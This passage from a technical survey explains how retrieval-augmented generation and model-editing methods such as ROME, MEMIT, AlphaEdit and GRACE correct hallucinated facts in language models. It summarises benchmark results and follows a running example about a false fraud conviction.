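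*Skills That Don't Exist* (2026) describes a task in which web search helped little. The researchers asked models to recommend skills, which are add-ons for AI agents, and told them to verify each name before answering. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a hallucination rate of 49.4% even with search. A web search can confirm that people use a phrase, but not that a skill of that name exists. Searching a complete catalogue of skills would have shown whether each one existed, so the choice of which collection to search can matter more than having search at all.

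The system could say that it found nothing, but this remedy also has drawbacks. In the same study, one model working without search recommended no skills for 56.8% of the prompts, and 36.7% of the recommendations it did make were still invented.

### Insufficient context

Passages can be relevant and still not answer the question. A report that lists Maran among the people in court, without saying why she was there, doesn't settle whether she was convicted. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines the context for a question as sufficient if and only if some plausible answer follows from the information in the passages.

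The definition of sufficient context doesn't require the answer to be true, so a system can apply it to a new question without having the right answer. A newspaper story that wrongly reports Maran's conviction is sufficient context for the question of whether she was convicted, so context can be sufficient even when its source is unreliable.

Joren and colleagues used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to sort questions by this definition, and its labels matched human labels on 93% of 115 hard examples. It classified 55.4% of the questions they sampled from Musique, a test that requires combining several facts, as having insufficient context. Retrieval raised the number of right answers overall but made models less likely to abstain. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without passages and on 52% with them. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the share fell from 100% to 18.6%. Joren and colleagues suggest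 that any supplied text, even text that doesn't answer the question, may make a model more confident.

Making the system abstain whenever the context is insufficient would be easy, but it would discard many correct answers. The larger models still answered 35% to 62% of such questions correctly, mostly by recalling the answer or filling a gap from their weights, and sometimes by guessing correctly between two options.

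Joren and colleagues instead combined a label for whether the context was sufficient with the model's own estimate of how likely its answer was to be correct. A simple statistical model used both to predict hallucinations, and the system withheld any answer whose predicted risk was too high. Compared with using the model's confidence alone, this raised the share of correct answers among the questions the system answered. The largest gain was 2 to 10 percentage points, depending on the model. The risk threshold is adjustable, so a medical service could choose to answer fewer questions with fewer errors.

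Fine-tuning was less successful. Joren and colleagues trained models on examples in which "I don't know" replaced the original answer. The models often gave more right answers afterwards, but they still hallucinated more than they abstained.

### When passages and weights disagree

A model that has learned the false conviction may not follow a court report that contradicts it. Farahani and Johansson (2024), in *Deciphering the Interplay of Parametric and Non-parametric Memory in Retrieval-augmented Language Models*, studied such conflicts in ATLAS, a RAG model pretrained together with its retriever. They kept only questions that ATLAS could answer correctly without a passage, then replaced the right answer in each question's passage with a wrong one of the same type.

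ATLAS usually based its answer on the passage. Asked for the capital of Sweden, it answered Stockholm with a probability of 0.84 when the passage was accurate. When the passage read "In 1634, Milan became the official capital of Sweden", it answered Milan with a probability of 0.95. When the sentence named Milan as the capital of Italy instead, it answered Stockholm with a probability of 0.64.

To find out how this happens, Farahani and Johansson ran the model on two versions of a passage and copied hidden states from one run into the other to see which ones changed the answer. They found signs that the model first checks whether the passage is relevant, partly using the words for the subject and the relation, and then copies the answer from it.

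The first step is crude. Given the sentence "Milan became well-known in Sweden since 1634", which does not mention a capital, ATLAS answered "Milan" with a probability of 0.98. Similarly, a passage that mentions Maran and someone else's conviction might lead a model to say that Maran was convicted. ATLAS is small and old by current standards, so newer models may judge relevance better.

A model can also make the opposite mistake and ignore a correct passage. Magesh and colleagues suspect that this is a particular risk in law, where the training data may cover a general rule far more than the exception that applies.

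Tang and colleagues tested a remedy called parametric RAG, which turns each document into a small change Δθ to the model's weights by training on paraphrases of the document and questions about it. For each question, the system adds up the changes for the retrieved documents and applies them before the model answers. This made models follow the documents more often when the documents conflicted with what the models had learned in training. On ordinary questions it didn't consistently beat placing the text in the prompt, but doing both worked best. The main drawback is that the original method needs a separate set of weight changes for every document in the store, and these must be retrained whenever the document is edited.

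### False and outdated sources

A legal source may be correct when it is written and wrong a year later. In 2022, the US Supreme Court overturned the "undue burden" test for abortion laws, but Ask Practical Law AI still gave it as the current standard, even though all three articles it cited discussed the reversal. Lexis+ AI described an overturned decision as good law and cited the case that had overturned it.

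Keeping the store up to date is therefore part of the method. Ordinary RAG adds new documents without revising the old ones. *Language Modeling with Editable External Knowledge* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents ERASE, which revises the store whenever a document arrives. The store holds short statements of fact, each with a record of when it was true or false. ERASE retrieves the statements closest to the new document and has a language model decide whether the document supports each one, contradicts it or leaves it unchanged. The model then rewrites contradicted statements where it can and marks the rest as false. If the store contains "Mary and Bob work at UPS" and the new document reports that Mary was fired, the statement becomes "Bob works at UPS". Finally, ERASE adds the new facts from the document.

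Li and colleagues tested ERASE on a stream of 1,149 news articles and on invented conversations in which people changed jobs or took up hobbies. After all the articles had arrived, ERASE was 13 percentage points more accurate than ordinary RAG with the model Mixtral, and about 6 points more accurate with Llama 3. In a later version, Li and colleagues (2025) report a gain of 11% from adding ERASE to Self-RAG, another retrieval method.

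In the conversation results, ERASE with Llama raised accuracy from 55.2% to 65.2% on facts that had changed at least twice, but lowered it from 84.4% to 82.0% on facts that had never changed. A version that stored separate facts but never revised them scored 82.6% on the unchanged facts, so most of the loss came from breaking documents into short statements.

ERASE did badly when a change had unstated consequences. For example, if Bob moves to Google, he gains new colleagues and loses his old ones. On facts that had changed once indirectly, ERASE with Mixtral scored 20.1% and ordinary RAG 20.9%. The retriever often failed to find all the statements that needed changing, and the small models often failed to infer the indirect changes. Likewise, a correction about Maran could fix "Maran was convicted of fraud" but leave "Maran has a criminal record" unchanged.

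Automatic revision can also spread errors. If somebody adds a false report, ERASE will rewrite true statements to agree with it. Li and colleagues recommend checking sources before adding them to the store and point out that a person can inspect each change.

### Checking citations

Unlike a model answering from its weights, a RAG system can show its sources, so readers can check its answers against them. Checking only that a source exists catches just the crudest errors. On HalluHard, models with web search still often cited a suitable source but attributed details to it that it did not contain, which a reader can notice only by reading the source. Magesh and colleagues found that Westlaw sometimes based a statement on an overturned case without citing it. They suspect that the product removes citations to overturned cases after writing the answer, which would hide the source from a lawyer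 who needs to know that the case was overturned.

Software can do some of this checking. A system can link only to pages it has opened. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* suggests this as one possible reason for the low rate of invented links from OpenAI's agent. A second model can also compare each claim with its source, as HalluHard's judge does.

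Building citations into the product may also reduce hallucination. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) compared three products that answered questions about the same documents. Google's NotebookLM, which explicitly cites passages, hallucinated in 2 of 15 responses, ChatGPT in 6 of 15 and Gemini in 4 of 10. This is weak evidence that citations help, because there were so few responses and the products differ in many other ways.

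### Correcting the Maran error with RAG

After a developer adds the court report to the store and removes or marks the mistaken newspaper story, the question "Was Ilse Maran convicted of fraud?" should retrieve the report, and a capable model will probably answer no. "What part did Maran play in the trial?" should also work, because it names her and the report answers it.

Less direct questions are riskier. If a user asks for examples of engineers convicted of fraud, the query doesn't mention Maran, so the search may return articles about other people, and the model may add her name from its weights. A question about whether she could serve as a company director might not retrieve the report either.

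Specificity is mostly good, since the report affects only the questions that retrieve it. But a question about the man the court did convict will probably retrieve the same report, and the model then has to distinguish the two people.

The customer-service firm has no such document to add. Even for Maran, the fix works only in the system that stores the report, so anyone who runs the same model without the report can still get the false answer.

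## Model editing: rewriting a fact in the weights

In model editing, a developer corrects parametric memory by changing some of the model's weights, so that the model describes Ilse Maran as a witness even without a court report in the prompt. An edit usually changes one or a few matrices, so the developer has to know which weights to change and by how much.

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) offered an answer to both questions in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They worked mainly on GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights in 48 layers. Many later methods extend their method or are compared against it.

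### Causal tracing

Meng and colleagues represent a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Space Needle", "is located in" and "Seattle". Causal tracing involves running the model three times to find the hidden states that matter most when it completes a sentence like "The Space Needle is in downtown".

In the clean run, the model processes the sentence normally and the program saves every hidden state. In the corrupted run, the program adds random noise to the numbers that represent the subject's tokens as they enter the model. This obscures which building the sentence is about, and "Seattle" becomes much less probable. In the restored run, the program adds the same noise but puts back the hidden state from the clean run at one token and one layer. If "Seattle" becomes more probable again, that state carries information the model needs for the answer.

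The researchers did this for 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL already completed correctly. The noise cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%, a total effect they report as 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points on average, nearly half of the loss. States in the final layers at the end of the sentence also had a strong effect, which was expected because the model computes its answer from them.

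Both attention and the feed-forward block add to the hidden state in each layer, so Meng and colleagues tested them separately. Restoring a single block's output made little difference, so they restored the outputs of one type of block across ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the last token of the subject, the feed-forward blocks recovered up to 6.6 points and attention only 1.6. They also restored a hidden state in a low layer while holding the feed-forward blocks above it at their corrupted outputs. The low-layer states lost their effect, which suggests that the information has to pass through the feed-forward blocks in the middle layers to affect the prediction.

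These are averages, and some facts don't fit the pattern. For the location of Mitsubishi Electric's headquarters, the decisive token was in "Mitsubishi" and the last word hardly mattered. The noise also has to be strong, because with about a third of the usual amount, the total effect was too small to trace.

### Facts as keys and values

Based on these results, Meng and colleagues proposed that the middle feed-forward blocks store facts about a subject and retrieve them at the last token of the subject's name. Attention in later layers would then copy the information to the end of the sentence, where the model produces its answer.

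A feed-forward block contains two weight matrices. The first turns the hidden state into a longer list of numbers, and a simple function then suppresses most of the negative ones. The second matrix, W, turns that list into the update that the block adds to the hidden state. Meng and colleagues call the input to W a key, k, and its output a value, v, so v = Wk. The key for "Space Needle" identifies the building, and the value encodes what the model has learned about it, including its city. A single matrix can store many such pairs, but similar keys will interfere with each other.

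If this hypothesis is right, changing the value for one key should change one fact. Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) makes this kind of change, so it was a test of the hypothesis as well as a way to edit models. Later work has questioned how much a successful edit proves about where a fact is stored.

### The ROME update

Suppose the block already stores a set of keys, which form the columns of a matrix K, and their values, which form the columns of V. ROME assumes that W is the best fit to these pairs, meaning that it minimises the total squared error ‖WK − V‖². Any such W satisfies

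WKKᵀ = VKᵀ

The developer wants a new matrix Ŵ that fits the old pairs as closely as possible while sending one chosen key k exactly to a new value v. The exact condition, Ŵk = v, brings an unknown vector Λ (a Lagrange multiplier) into the equation:

ŴKKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λkᵀ

Subtracting the first equation from the second, and writing C for KKᵀ, gives

(Ŵ − W)C = Λkᵀ

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ

Multiplying the last line by k and replacing Ŵk with v gives the remaining unknown:

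Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

The numerator is the difference between the value the developer wants and the one the block now produces. The update also changes the block's output for any other key k′, by Λ times the number (C⁻¹k)ᵀk′, so that output stays nearly the same only if the number is close to zero. C describes which directions the stored keys use most, and C⁻¹ steers the edit away from them. The keys a model stored in training are unknown, so Meng and colleagues estimate C from the keys the block computes while the model processes Wikipedia text.

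A block with keys and values of only two numbers shows the arithmetic. Let W be the identity matrix, which returns every key unchanged, and let the stored keys be (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1). Then

C = [[2, 1], [1, 2]]

The edit should change the value of (1,0) from (1,0) to (0,1). Here C⁻¹k is (2/3, −1/3), v − Wk is (−1, 1), and the bottom of the fraction is 2/3, so Λ is (−1.5, 1.5). The new matrix is

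Ŵ = [[0, 0.5], [1, 0.5]]

The edited key now gives exactly (0,1). But the output for (0,1), which should have stayed the same, has moved to (0.5, 0.5), and the output for (1,1) has moved to (0.5, 1.5). Some damage was unavoidable because the key (1,1) is the sum of the other two, so its output must be the sum of theirs, and changing one output changes at least one more. A cruder update that ignored C would have left the output for (0,1) alone but moved the output for (1,1) to (0,2). ROME splits the change between both keys, which halves the total squared error on them.

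### Choosing the key and the value

To find the key, ROME runs the model on 50 inputs, each a random piece of text two to ten tokens long followed by the subject's name. It then averages the input to W at the last token of the name across these runs, so that the key depends less on the text before the name.

ROME has to search for the value, because nobody knows in advance which list of numbers represents "is in Paris". It starts with a trial value, puts it in place of the block's output at the last token of the name, and adjusts it step by step until the model gives the new object a high probability. A second term in the objective penalises any change in how the model continues "The Space Needle is a". Without it, the optimisation might find a value that produces "Paris" but makes the model treat the Space Needle as something other than a tower. The weights stay fixed during this search,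 and ROME updates W only once it has both the key and the value.

Meng and colleagues also tried inserting facts at different layers and tokens. Edits worked best in the middle layers at the subject's last token, and generalisation peaked at the 18th layer, close to where they had found the strongest effects with causal tracing.

### What ROME achieved in 2022

The first test used 10,000 questions from zsRE, a set of factual questions that each come with a paraphrase and an unrelated question. ROME had an efficacy of 99.8%, and ordinary fine-tuning of a single layer on the new answer scored 99.6%, though some other methods scored much lower. Specificity, measured as accuracy on the unrelated questions, barely differed between methods. It was 24.2% before editing and between 23.2% and 24.9% afterwards, because a randomly chosen question is rarely close enough to the edited fact to be affected.

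They therefore built a harder test, COUNTERFACT, with 21,919 false statements for an editor to insert, such as that the physicist Pierre Curie worked in medicine. The effect of an edit is easier to see when the model initially gives the new answer a low probability. To measure specificity, COUNTERFACT includes prompts about neighbours, meaning other subjects for which the old answer is correct. If an edit places the Eiffel Tower outside Paris, for example, the model should still place the Louvre in Paris. An edit passes the efficacy and generalisation tests if the new answer becomes more probable than the old one, and it passes the specificity test if the old answer remains more probable for a neighbour.

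| Model and method | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, unedited | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| MEND | 99.1% | 65.4% | 37.9% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |
| GPT-J, unedited | 16.3% | 18.6% | 83.0% |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0% | 96.6% | 10.3% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.6% | 47.9% | 78.6% |
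| MEND | 97.4% | 53.6% | 53.9% |
| ROME | 99.9% | 99.1% | 78.9% |

Fine-tuning GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, had perfect efficacy, but the model then got nearly 90% of the neighbouring prompts wrong. In effect, it had learned to give the new answer to similar questions too. Limiting how far the weights could change protected its answers to those prompts but halved generalisation. ROME was the only method in the comparison that did well on all three measures.

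These results are now mainly of historical interest. The models are small and old, and ROME changes only one fact at a time. The scoring is also lenient, because an edit that gives the new answer a probability of 2% and the old one 1% counts as a success, even if the model would write something else.

Results for longer outputs were more mixed. Fifteen volunteers compared texts from models edited with ROME and with limited fine-tuning. They were 1.8 times as likely to rate ROME's text as more consistent with the inserted fact, but they found it somewhat less fluent. After the edit about Curie, the model also wrote that he had invented the first vaccine. The model had generalised in a sense, by carrying the new profession into a sentence about something else, but it had also produced a new hallucination. Meng and colleagues warn that an edited model will generate plausible guesses to go with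 the inserted fact.

### MEMIT: many facts across several layers

*Mass Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2023) extended the approach to many facts at once. Its method, MEMIT, spreads the change across several feed-forward blocks, such as layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J, instead of making it all in one matrix. The earlier version of the paper, *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), reports that MEMIT could handle about 100 times as many edits as other approaches.

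For each layer, MEMIT collects the new keys in a matrix K₁ and the values it wants for them in V₁. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) gives the update as

Δ = (V₁ − WK₁)K₁ᵀ(C + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

ROME fits the new fact exactly. MEMIT instead minimises the combined error on new and old facts, so it makes only a partial edit when a full one would do too much damage. In the two-number example, with equal weight on all the pairs, the output for (1,0) moves only 40% of the way to its target, to (0.6, 0.4). This smaller edit keeps the output for (0,1) closer to its original value, moving it only to (0.2, 0.8). In practice, the developer chooses how much weight to give the old facts.

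Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization*, derived a general formula for this trade-off. For a single edit, the block's output moves by the fraction E/(1 + E) of the desired change. For MEMIT,

E = kᵀC⁻¹k / μ

where μ is the weight on the old facts. In the example, E is 2/3, which gives the 40%. E is large when the new key points in a direction that few stored keys use. Across 10,000 COUNTERFACT edits on two models, those with a low E tended to fail but did little harm, while those with a high E usually succeeded but disturbed other facts more.

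### AlphaEdit: changing only the unused directions

*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) protects old facts more strictly. It allows only updates Δ that satisfy ΔK₀ = 0, where K₀ contains the keys to protect. This means (W + Δ)K₀ = WK₀, so the block's output for those keys does not change.

To find them, it computes keys for 100,000 facts from Wikipedia and works out which directions those keys use. It then builds a projection matrix P that keeps only the part of a change lying in the unused directions. For example, suppose each key has three numbers, the protected keys are (1,0,0) and (0,1,0), and the new key is (1,0,1). Only the third direction is free, so the edit can act only through the new key's third number. Both protected keys have a zero there, so their outputs don't change.

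The same procedure would fail in the earlier two-number example, because the stored keys already use both available directions and P would remove any change. Real blocks have far more directions because their keys are longer. Each key in Llama 3 8B, Meta's 2024 model with eight billion weights, has 14,336 numbers. Even there, almost no direction is completely unused, so Fang and colleagues treat a direction as free if the protected keys barely use it. The guarantee is therefore approximate in practice, and it covers only the sampled facts.

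AlphaEdit also penalises changes to the outputs for facts that it edited earlier. Its full update, with those earlier keys in K_p, is

Δ = (V₁ − WK₁)K₁ᵀP(K_pK_pᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹

Fang and colleagues made 2,000 edits in sequence to Llama 3 8B. Their method's efficacy on COUNTERFACT was 98.9%, compared with 65.7% for MEMIT and 64.4% for ROME. Its specificity was 67.9%, compared with 51.6% for MEMIT, 49.4% for ROME and 89.5% for the unedited model. A model choosing at random between the two answers would score about 50% on each measure, so ROME and MEMIT had come close to destroying the model. The difference was much smaller on GPT-J, where MEMIT still had an efficacy of 98.6%.

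*Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit are all cases of a single objective, which puts one weight on the new facts and another on the old ones. Raising the first weight without limit gives ROME's exact edit, raising the second without limit gives AlphaEdit's strict protection of the old facts, and MEMIT lies between the two.

### MEND: a network that predicts the weight change

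MEND instead uses the gradient, which indicates how to change each weight to make a new answer more probable. Applying the gradient directly is ordinary fine-tuning, which can easily spoil the model's answers to other questions. MEND trains a small separate network, called a hypernetwork, to turn the gradient into a better-targeted change.

A weight matrix can contain tens of millions of numbers, so its full gradient would be too large for a small network to process. But for one token, the gradient is the product of two short lists, the layer's input and the error signal at its output. MEND's network transforms these lists and multiplies the results to produce the weight change. Training on many practice edits rewards changes that also work on paraphrases and penalises those that alter unrelated answers. Once trained, the network computes each new edit quickly.

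The method's weakness also comes from its training. *UltraEdit* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that the hypernetwork stays fixed while each edit changes the model, so the hypernetwork's predictions become less suitable as edits accumulate. According to *HiEdit* (2026), a later method called RLEdit addresses this by using reinforcement learning to train the hypernetwork on whole sequences of edits.

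### SERAC, GRACE and WISE: edits in a side memory

A developer can also leave the original weights unchanged and store the edits separately. The three best-known methods of this kind differ in what they store and how they decide when to use it.

SERAC keeps the corrections as text. A classifier compares each new question with the stored corrections. If one applies, a small second model uses it to answer the question. Otherwise, the original model answers. SERAC closely resembles retrieval-augmented generation, but its store contains only corrections and a separate model applies them.

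At one layer of the model, GRACE saves the hidden state that a faulty prompt produces, a replacement for the layer's output, and a radius. When a later prompt produces a hidden state within that radius, GRACE substitutes the saved output. Otherwise, the model runs unchanged. A small radius protects other facts but misses paraphrases, because a differently worded question may produce a hidden state outside it.

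WISE copies one of the model's feed-forward matrices and makes all the edits to the copy. A router sends each question to either the copy or the original matrix, which is called the main memory. Because the edits are in the weights, they can also change the answers to related questions, as in ROME. Questions sent to the main memory get the original answers.

All three depend on recognising which questions an edit covers. In *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization*, Jung, Son and Lim (2026) tested two of them on Llama 3.1 8B, applying edits from MQuAKE, a dataset of facts, one after another. They scored answers the model generated freely, whereas many earlier tests supplied the correct preceding tokens of the answer at each step, which makes success easier. AlphaEdit's efficacy was 91.2% with that help and 60.4% without it.

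| Method | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE | 3.5% | 4.6% | 71.4% |
| WISE | 19.3% | 14.7% | 12.1% |
| MEMIT | 1.4% | 1.4% | 1.0% |
| AlphaEdit | 60.4% | 51.4% | 20.9% |
| GLIME | 83.0% | 80.0% | 37.9% |

GRACE preserved the model best but barely changed its answers. Jung and colleagues developed GLIME, which trains the feed-forward weights on the new answer together with a few earlier edits. It also trains on pairs of better and worse replies to unrelated prompts, so that the model keeps its general writing quality, and it blocks changes in the directions that earlier edits used.

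### Which methods lead now

Research in 2025 and 2026 has concentrated on long sequences of edits, because corrections arrive over time and developers don't want to restart from the original model for each one. AlphaEdit was the standard method for a while, but its protection has limits. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, reproduced its results at 2,000 edits, but at 5,000 edits its efficacy on Llama 3 8B fell from 99.3% to 49.0%, about chance level. AlphaEdit worked well on Qwen2.5-3B but failed on the small models Phi-3 and Gemma 2, possibly because their layers have a different structure.

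UltraEdit, by Gu and colleagues, is among the strongest methods for making very large numbers of edits. For each correction, it takes a hidden state and a gradient from the model, rescales them using their average and spread over all the edits so far, and calculates the weight change in a single step. The rescaling stops the changes from growing as the model drifts. UltraEdit doesn't need a trained hypernetwork or a named subject. Gu and colleagues applied up to two million edits. Their method was more than seven times as fast as the previous leading method and could edit a model with seven billion weights on a consumer graphics card with 24 GB of memory.

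Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Edits, More Stable*, found that UltraEdit and RLEdit both collapsed without this rescaling. With it, the second half of a long sequence of edits went better when the researchers had also run the first half, because the early edits gave more accurate estimates of the average and spread. Their method, StableEdit, therefore begins with warm-up edits.

Two methods from November 2026 do well in the harder case where each edit arrives separately. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* starts from the observation that MEMIT copes with 10,000 facts in one batch but breaks down when they arrive one by one. The paper's remedy is to make the sequence give the same result as the batch. For each edit i, the program calculates the missing part of the value from the original weights W₀, so that rᵢ = vᵢ − W₀kᵢ. It then keeps two running sums over the edits so far:

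A = λ₁Σkᵢkᵢᵀ + λ₂K₀K₀ᵀ

B = λ₁Σrᵢkᵢᵀ

The edited matrix is W₀ + BA⁻¹, however many steps the editing takes. λ₁ and λ₂ are the weights on the new and old facts, respectively. Liu and colleagues prove that, with this method, the size of the change to the model's weights has a fixed upper limit. With ordinary MEMIT, the limit grows in proportion to the number of edits. The equivalence is exact only if the edits in each layer don't depend on those in earlier layers.

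After 10,000 single edits to Qwen3-8B, this version of MEMIT had an efficacy of 91.3% on COUNTERFACT. But generalisation was only 49.0%, so about half of the paraphrases failed under a stricter scoring rule that requires the new answer to be the model's top choice. On zsRE, generalisation was 84.5%. The model scored 70.5% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, down from 72.5% after the first 1,000 edits.

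The other method, GEDIT, comes from *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization*. It protects the directions that stored keys use most and adjusts μ for each edit to give hard edits more freedom than easy ones. AlphaEdit collapsed completely on Llama 3 8B over 10,000 single COUNTERFACT edits. When Liu and colleagues gave it GEDIT's way of protecting old facts, its efficacy was 77.8%. GEDIT took about 12 hours to make the 10,000 edits on one GPU, or roughly four seconds per edit.

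No method is clearly the best overall. Each method's developers ran the comparisons that favour it, and they used different models, scoring rules and numbers of edits per step. Liu and colleagues found that the number of edits per step can alone determine whether a rival method works or collapses. Most of the tests also used models with eight billion weights or fewer, far smaller than the leading commercial systems.

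### Applying ROME to the Maran error

A developer correcting a single error doesn't need a method that still works after 10,000 edits. ROME requires the correction to be written as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Ilse Maran", "role at the fraud trial" and "witness". The prompt could be "Ilse Maran's role at the fraud trial was that of a", which the unedited model completes with "convicted defendant".

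ROME first runs the model on her name after 50 random openings and averages the keys at the name's last token. It then searches for a value that makes "witness" the most probable completion while changing the model's continuation of "Ilse Maran is a" as little as possible. If the weights already encoded that she was an engineer, this should help preserve that fact. Finally, ROME changes one matrix in a middle layer. The developer can now delete the court report, since the model can complete the prompt without it.

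Efficacy on that prompt would probably be close to perfect. The question "Was Ilse Maran convicted of fraud?" already tests generalisation, because the developer edited her role and not the verdict. It contains her full name, so it should produce a similar key and retrieve the new value, but the model still has to infer that a witness was not the person convicted. Editing the yes-or-no question instead would correct that answer but would not add her role at the trial to the model.

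Questions that start from the trial are harder. Meng and colleagues note that ROME's edits work in one direction, so "The Space Needle is in Seattle" and "The landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits. If a user asks who was convicted at the trial, the model may produce Maran's name from a key for the trial, which the edit didn't target. Retrieval has a similar gap when a query leaves out her name. Shortened names could also cause trouble, because the 50 random openings vary what comes before "Ilse Maran" but don't include the keys the model computes for "the engineer" or "Ms Maran".

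The man the court did convict is the kind of neighbour that COUNTERFACT tests, because the old answer is correct for him. ROME lowered GPT-J's score on such neighbours from 83.0% to 78.9%, so the edit poses a small risk to him. Someone whose name resembles the edited subject's might be at greater risk, if the model computes similar keys for the two.

Editing has an advantage over retrieval in that every copy of the edited model includes the correction, without needing a document store. But only someone with access to the weights can make the edit, and copies downloaded earlier keep the error. The method also works equally well for inserting false statements. COUNTERFACT consists entirely of them, and someone could use the same update to make a model falsely state that Maran has a criminal record.

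The customer-service firm can't use ROME this way because its model's insults have no single subject from which to derive a key and no single object to replace.

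## Do edited facts hold?

An editing method can score high on zsRE and COUNTERFACT and may still fail to fix the error about Ilse Maran. Editing tests often use facts that the model already had right, prompts close to the edited one and lenient scoring. Since 2023, researchers have tested whether edits correct real errors, carry over to facts that follow from the correction, hold after many further edits and appear in freely written answers.

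### Correcting real hallucinations

A test can only measure correction if the model was wrong beforehand. In *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that models were often already right. Before any editing, Meta's Llama 2 7B correctly answered 37% of the questions in a version of zsRE, and 47% and 61% in two other common datasets. The best methods then scored 95% or more, but part of that score came from questions the model could already answer. COUNTERFACT avoids this problem by replacing known facts with falsehoods, but that is a different task from correcting errors.

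Huang and colleagues therefore built HalluEditBench. They took facts from Wikidata, a public database, turned them into questions with a single right answer and kept the ones that a model got wrong. The benchmark has over 6,000 of these hallucinations, roughly 2,000 for each of three models, covering 9 domains and 26 topics. Each model is tested only on questions it got wrong, so its efficacy before editing is 0%.

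They compared seven methods, which generally ranked as follows on efficacy, from worst to best: FT-L, FT-M, MEMIT, ROME, LoRA, ICE and GRACE. FT-L and FT-M are restricted forms of fine-tuning, and LoRA trains small matrices added to the model's own. ICE, or in-context editing, states the new fact in the prompt. FT-M's score fell furthest, from almost 100% on the older datasets, where it was level with LoRA, to only about 60% when correcting real hallucinations in two of the three models.

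GRACE's first place is misleading because the efficacy questions repeat the ones that exposed the errors. This favors GRACE, which stores a replacement for a particular hidden state. On paraphrased, yes-or-no, multiple-choice and reversed questions, the models did worse after a GRACE edit than before it. Only ICE improved results on these questions more than slightly.

To measure specificity, Huang and colleagues asked other questions about the same subject. After correcting the name of OpenAI's chief scientist, for example, they might ask who its chief executive is. With every method except FT-M and ICE, fewer than 40% of these answers stayed the same on Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. These questions are a harder test than COUNTERFACT's questions about neighbouring subjects, because ROME edits the key for the subject itself. An edit to Maran's role at the trial could therefore change the model's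 answers about her employer. But the measure counts every change, including from one wrong answer to another.

Huang and colleagues tested whether corrections hold when a user disputes them, telling each model up to ten times that its answer was wrong. On Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, facts edited into the weights with ROME and MEMIT mostly held, while those supplied by ICE and GRACE did not. On Llama 2 7B, facts from every method failed to hold.

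### Facts that follow from the edit

If Maran was a witness, she has no sentence to serve. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, call such consequences ripple effects and test for them in six ways. Applied to Maran, the tests would look like this:

| Test | What the edited model should get right |
|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | She has no sentence to serve |
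| Composition with the new answer | Her role at the trial involved giving evidence |
| Composition with another subject | If she founded a firm, that firm's founder was a witness |
| Subject aliasing | The correction also holds under another form of her name |
| Preservation | If she was also a witness at an earlier trial, she still was |
| Relation specificity | She is still an engineer |

Cohen and colleagues counted only edits that had worked on the original prompt, and only questions whose underlying facts the model could state before the edit, so a failure couldn't be due to the model lacking those facts. ROME, MEMIT and MEND averaged between 38% and 66% accuracy. On GPT-2 XL, ROME scored 26.5% on logical generalisation and about 38% on each kind of composition. Aliases were the exception, at 86.8% or higher in every setting, so a variant of Maran's name may cause less trouble than ROME's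 design suggests.

Edited models handled the logical consequences of an edit worst when its subject was well known. With ROME on GPT-J, accuracy on logical generalisation was 53.8% for randomly chosen subjects and 5.5% for popular ones, possibly because more facts depend on a popular subject. Maran is obscure, so an edit about Maran would be less affected by this problem.

In a sample of 200 failures by the first version of LLaMA after ROME edits, the model gave the old answer in only 20.5%. It produced something like "unknown" in 45% and another wrong or irrelevant answer in the rest. An edited model asked when Maran's sentence ends might therefore give a wrong date that it had never given before.

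ICE beat ROME by 29 points on this model. But ICE amounts to retrieval with a search that never fails, so a comparison with a real search system, such as the one in the WikiBigEdit benchmark, is fairer. When Huang and colleagues asked questions that took two to six steps of reasoning, ICE improved only marginally on the unedited models, and the other methods mostly did worse than no edit.

One defence of editing is that nobody can define all the consequences an edit should have. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* gives the example of an edit that names Reggie Miller, instead of Michael Jordan, as the most valuable player in American basketball in 1998. It is unclear whether the model should then also say that Miller played for Jordan's team. This defence is strong against tests that insert falsehoods but weaker for true corrections, because what follows from Maran having been a witness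 is a matter of fact. The editing methods also did poorly on the part of Cohen and colleagues' benchmark that used real, recent facts.

Other work has tried to change related facts along with the edited one. ChainEdit follows logical rules from the edited fact to others, and *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) proposes optimising an edit together with the facts around it.

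### Collapse after many edits

Each edit changes weights that earlier edits depend on. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) made 1,000 successive edits to Llama 3 8B. Even with the field's usual lenient scoring, ROME's efficacy was 3.4% and MEMIT's was 0%. FT-M's efficacy was 92.5%, but its specificity was only 12.7%.

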